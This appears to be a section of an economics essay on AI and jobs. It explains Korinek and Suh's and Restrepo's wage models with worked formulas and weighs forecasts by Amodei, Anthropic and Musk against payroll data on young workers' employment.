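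In June he returned to the more pessimistic view, writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". That month Anthropic wrote in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that it could not say how much displacement there would be. According to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (2026), the company also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

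Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposals on how high unemployment goes. Those for 5% unemployment include training grants, looser occupational licensing and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, so an ordinary recession could raise it to 5% even if AI had no effect on jobs. Anthropic thought the situation to watch for was growth and unemployment accelerating together, which is close to the test Daniel Bell suggested in the 1960s.

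IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported on 25 November that Amodei was still warning of a crisis. Counting five years from this warning instead of his first moves the date from May 2030 to November 2031. Charles Platt had complained to Vinge about AI forecasts that are always the same number of years away.

### Korinek and Suh on running out of tasks

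Karnofsky's truck drivers are safe as long as there is always some work that machines can't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out what happens to wages if such work always remains and if it runs out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.

Some forecasts divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. A new occupation mostly combines old tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, and reading and judging the result. So a new occupation doesn't guarantee work for people if machines can already do its tasks.

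Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines of every kind), L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. The last quantity, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, because a restaurant with twice as many cooks and no waiters does not serve twice as many dinners. While labour is scarce, output Y and the wage w are

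Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/L)^(1/σ) · (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)

With σ = 0.5, A = 1, L = 1 and K = 4, these reduce to

Y = 1 / (Φ²/4 + (1 − Φ)²)

w = (Y · (1 − Φ))²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
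| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation helps workers at first because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines don't do. The wage peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks. After that, people crowd into the remaining tasks, and the wage falls even though output is still rising. At 80%, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some have to do the same work as machines for the same pay. From that point the formulas no longer apply, and the wage stays at A.

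More capital postpones the fall in wages. If investors had raised K from 4 to 9 by the time machines could do 80% of tasks, the wage would be 3.2 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks get, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. The brain's finite computing power suggests that there is a limit. If there isn't one, people always have some tasks left, and wages depend on how quickly the share of those tasks shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow by 2% a year if that share shrinks by 1% a year, and by 18% if it shrinks by 9%. Wage growth falls to 6% if the share shrinks by 15% a year, and wages collapse if it shrinks by more than 18%. The exact percentages mean little, since they come from a hypothetical economy that can grow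 by 18% a year, but they show that faster automation can help workers up to a point and then harm them.

In a simulation where AGI arrives over five years, wages collapse after about three years, well before machines can do everything. The wage falls by almost two-thirds, from the 1.4 implied by the starting values to 0.5.

In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of all work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse in this simulation too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. Karnofsky might count this as temporary, but a worker who was 57 at the start would be about 66, and close to retirement, before her pay began to recover.

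People could also decide to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Hanson found in 1998 that customers who prefer human service could have a similar effect. Scarce natural resources, however, could limit wage growth. If 10% of income goes to the owners of land and minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario with slow, steady automation.

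### Restrepo on work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers the long run, when AGI exists and computing power keeps growing without limit. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model starts with

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where ω is a kind of work, X is how much of it gets done, L is the human labour spent on it and Q is the computing power spent on it. The last term, α, is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, so machines could do anything if their owners used enough computing power. It might still be a waste to use them for everything.

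Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an indefinite rise in its price, as is likely true of energy production. Other work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, is supplementary. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. But they keep it only because it pays too little to be worth automating, so it can't raise wages.

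In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill. Let H be the number of workers, C the computing power needed to replace one of them and A the output from one unit of computing power. Then

Y = A · (Q + C · H)

W = A · C

where Q is now the economy's total computing power and W is the wage. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, each of whom 10 units of computing power could replace, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. The wage is $50,000. If the economy has 10,000 units, output is $100 million and workers receive half of it. If computing power grows to 990,000 units, output is $5 billion. The wage is still $50,000, but workers now receive 1% of output. Nobody has become poorer, and almost all the new income has gone to the owners of computers.

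Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers could produce more the old way, without AI, than they earn in the new economy, an efficient market would already have let them do so. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power. That corresponds to the first row of the table, where the wage is 1, and the wage is 1 again at the end. Both models allow wages to peak in between and then fall a long way.

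The proof also assumes that departing workers have somewhere to go. Restrepo concedes that it fails if they need land or energy that is also in demand in the AI economy. Applying comparative advantage to horses has the same problem. The proof also covers only the total across workers, so some could lose while others gain.

How suddenly workers lose pay depends on whether automation is limited by computing power or by algorithms. If computers are scarce, their owners automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computers are plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, a worker's pay can drop overnight when a program learns the last task that only people with her skills could do. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If an AI worker needed as much as a brain, all those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000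 people. Even if AGI were invented suddenly, ordinary employment would then continue for years while companies built more computers, unless the AI was far more efficient than a brain or found ways to become so.

The two models differ on whether a singularity occurs. In Korinek and Suh's model, output becomes infinite at a finite date if machines do enough of the research, because people reinvest part of the growing output in more machines. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate regardless of output, so in his model automating science speeds up growth, but output never becomes infinite.

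### Musk on saving for retirement

In January 2026 Elon Musk said on Peter Diamandis's podcast, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," adding, "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He expected AI and robots to end scarcity. Dan Clemmensen had similarly suggested to the Extropians in 1998 that money would soon be almost worthless.

RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true", and that everyone would have a "universally high income". Dean Anderson, the founder of the investment firm Kernel Wealth, replied that this was poor advice and a major risk for most people. Anderson makes money when people save, but he has a point. Someone who saves $10,000 a year from the age of 45 and earns 4% above inflation will have about $300,000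 at 65. She will have given up some holidays unnecessarily if Musk is right, but if she doesn't save and he is wrong, she will have to live on a state pension.

In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) wrote that AI could not suspend the basic laws of economics. She too expects it to make Americans richer, and holds shares in an index fund for that reason. Restrepo's model supports her choice, because if nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, people without a share of them will depend on whatever governments decide to pay. Musk, like Yudkowsky in 2001, assumes that the new wealth would be shared.

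Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that, in the run-up to the SpaceX share sale that made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, he was still predicting that money would one day not matter.

### Young workers and the payroll data

The most detailed evidence about jobs so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

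Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI had not caused widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

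The 19% gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it can arise without any young workers becoming unemployed. If each group starts with 100 young workers and ten leave exposed jobs to become electricians, the numbers become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only 2% below its 2022 level, though employment had grown in every older group.

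On a simple measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% now, a smaller increase than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but they used a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. The two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, so part of it may come from something else that hurt graduates. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. AI is probably part of the explanation, but these data can't show how large a part.

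In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. The Stanford economists cite this result in support of their own finding about total employment, although people often contrast the two studies. A hiring slump among people in their early twenties is too small to change the national mix of jobs much.

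In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg noted the tension with Amodei's warnings. McCrory pointed out that there is no occupation on the government's list in which Claude handles every task. He agreed that hiring of young people had weakened in jobs exposed to AI. His unemployment figures could easily miss that, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so assign no occupation to graduates who have never had one.

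### Which forecasts the data can test

Unemployment was nowhere near 10% in May 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, so the fastest version of that forecast was wrong. The slowest version runs until May 2030. The slump in hiring fits the sequence Axios described, in which companies stop creating jobs before they replace existing workers, but a mild adjustment would begin the same way. McCrory doesn't expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by July 2027. Nobody can check Musk's forecast before 2036.

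Karnofsky's ordering looks more plausible than when he proposed it, because METR found that AI was already speeding up AI research while American unemployment was close to 4%. But that unemployment rate is also consistent with the view that AI will never cause mass unemployment.

Today's wages and employment are very weak evidence of whether human tasks will run out. In the table above, the wage is 2.6 both when machines can do half of all tasks and when they can do 60%, although it is about to rise in the first case and already falling in the second. Korinek and Suh give a more extreme example, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, so even perfect payroll data would give little warning of the fall.
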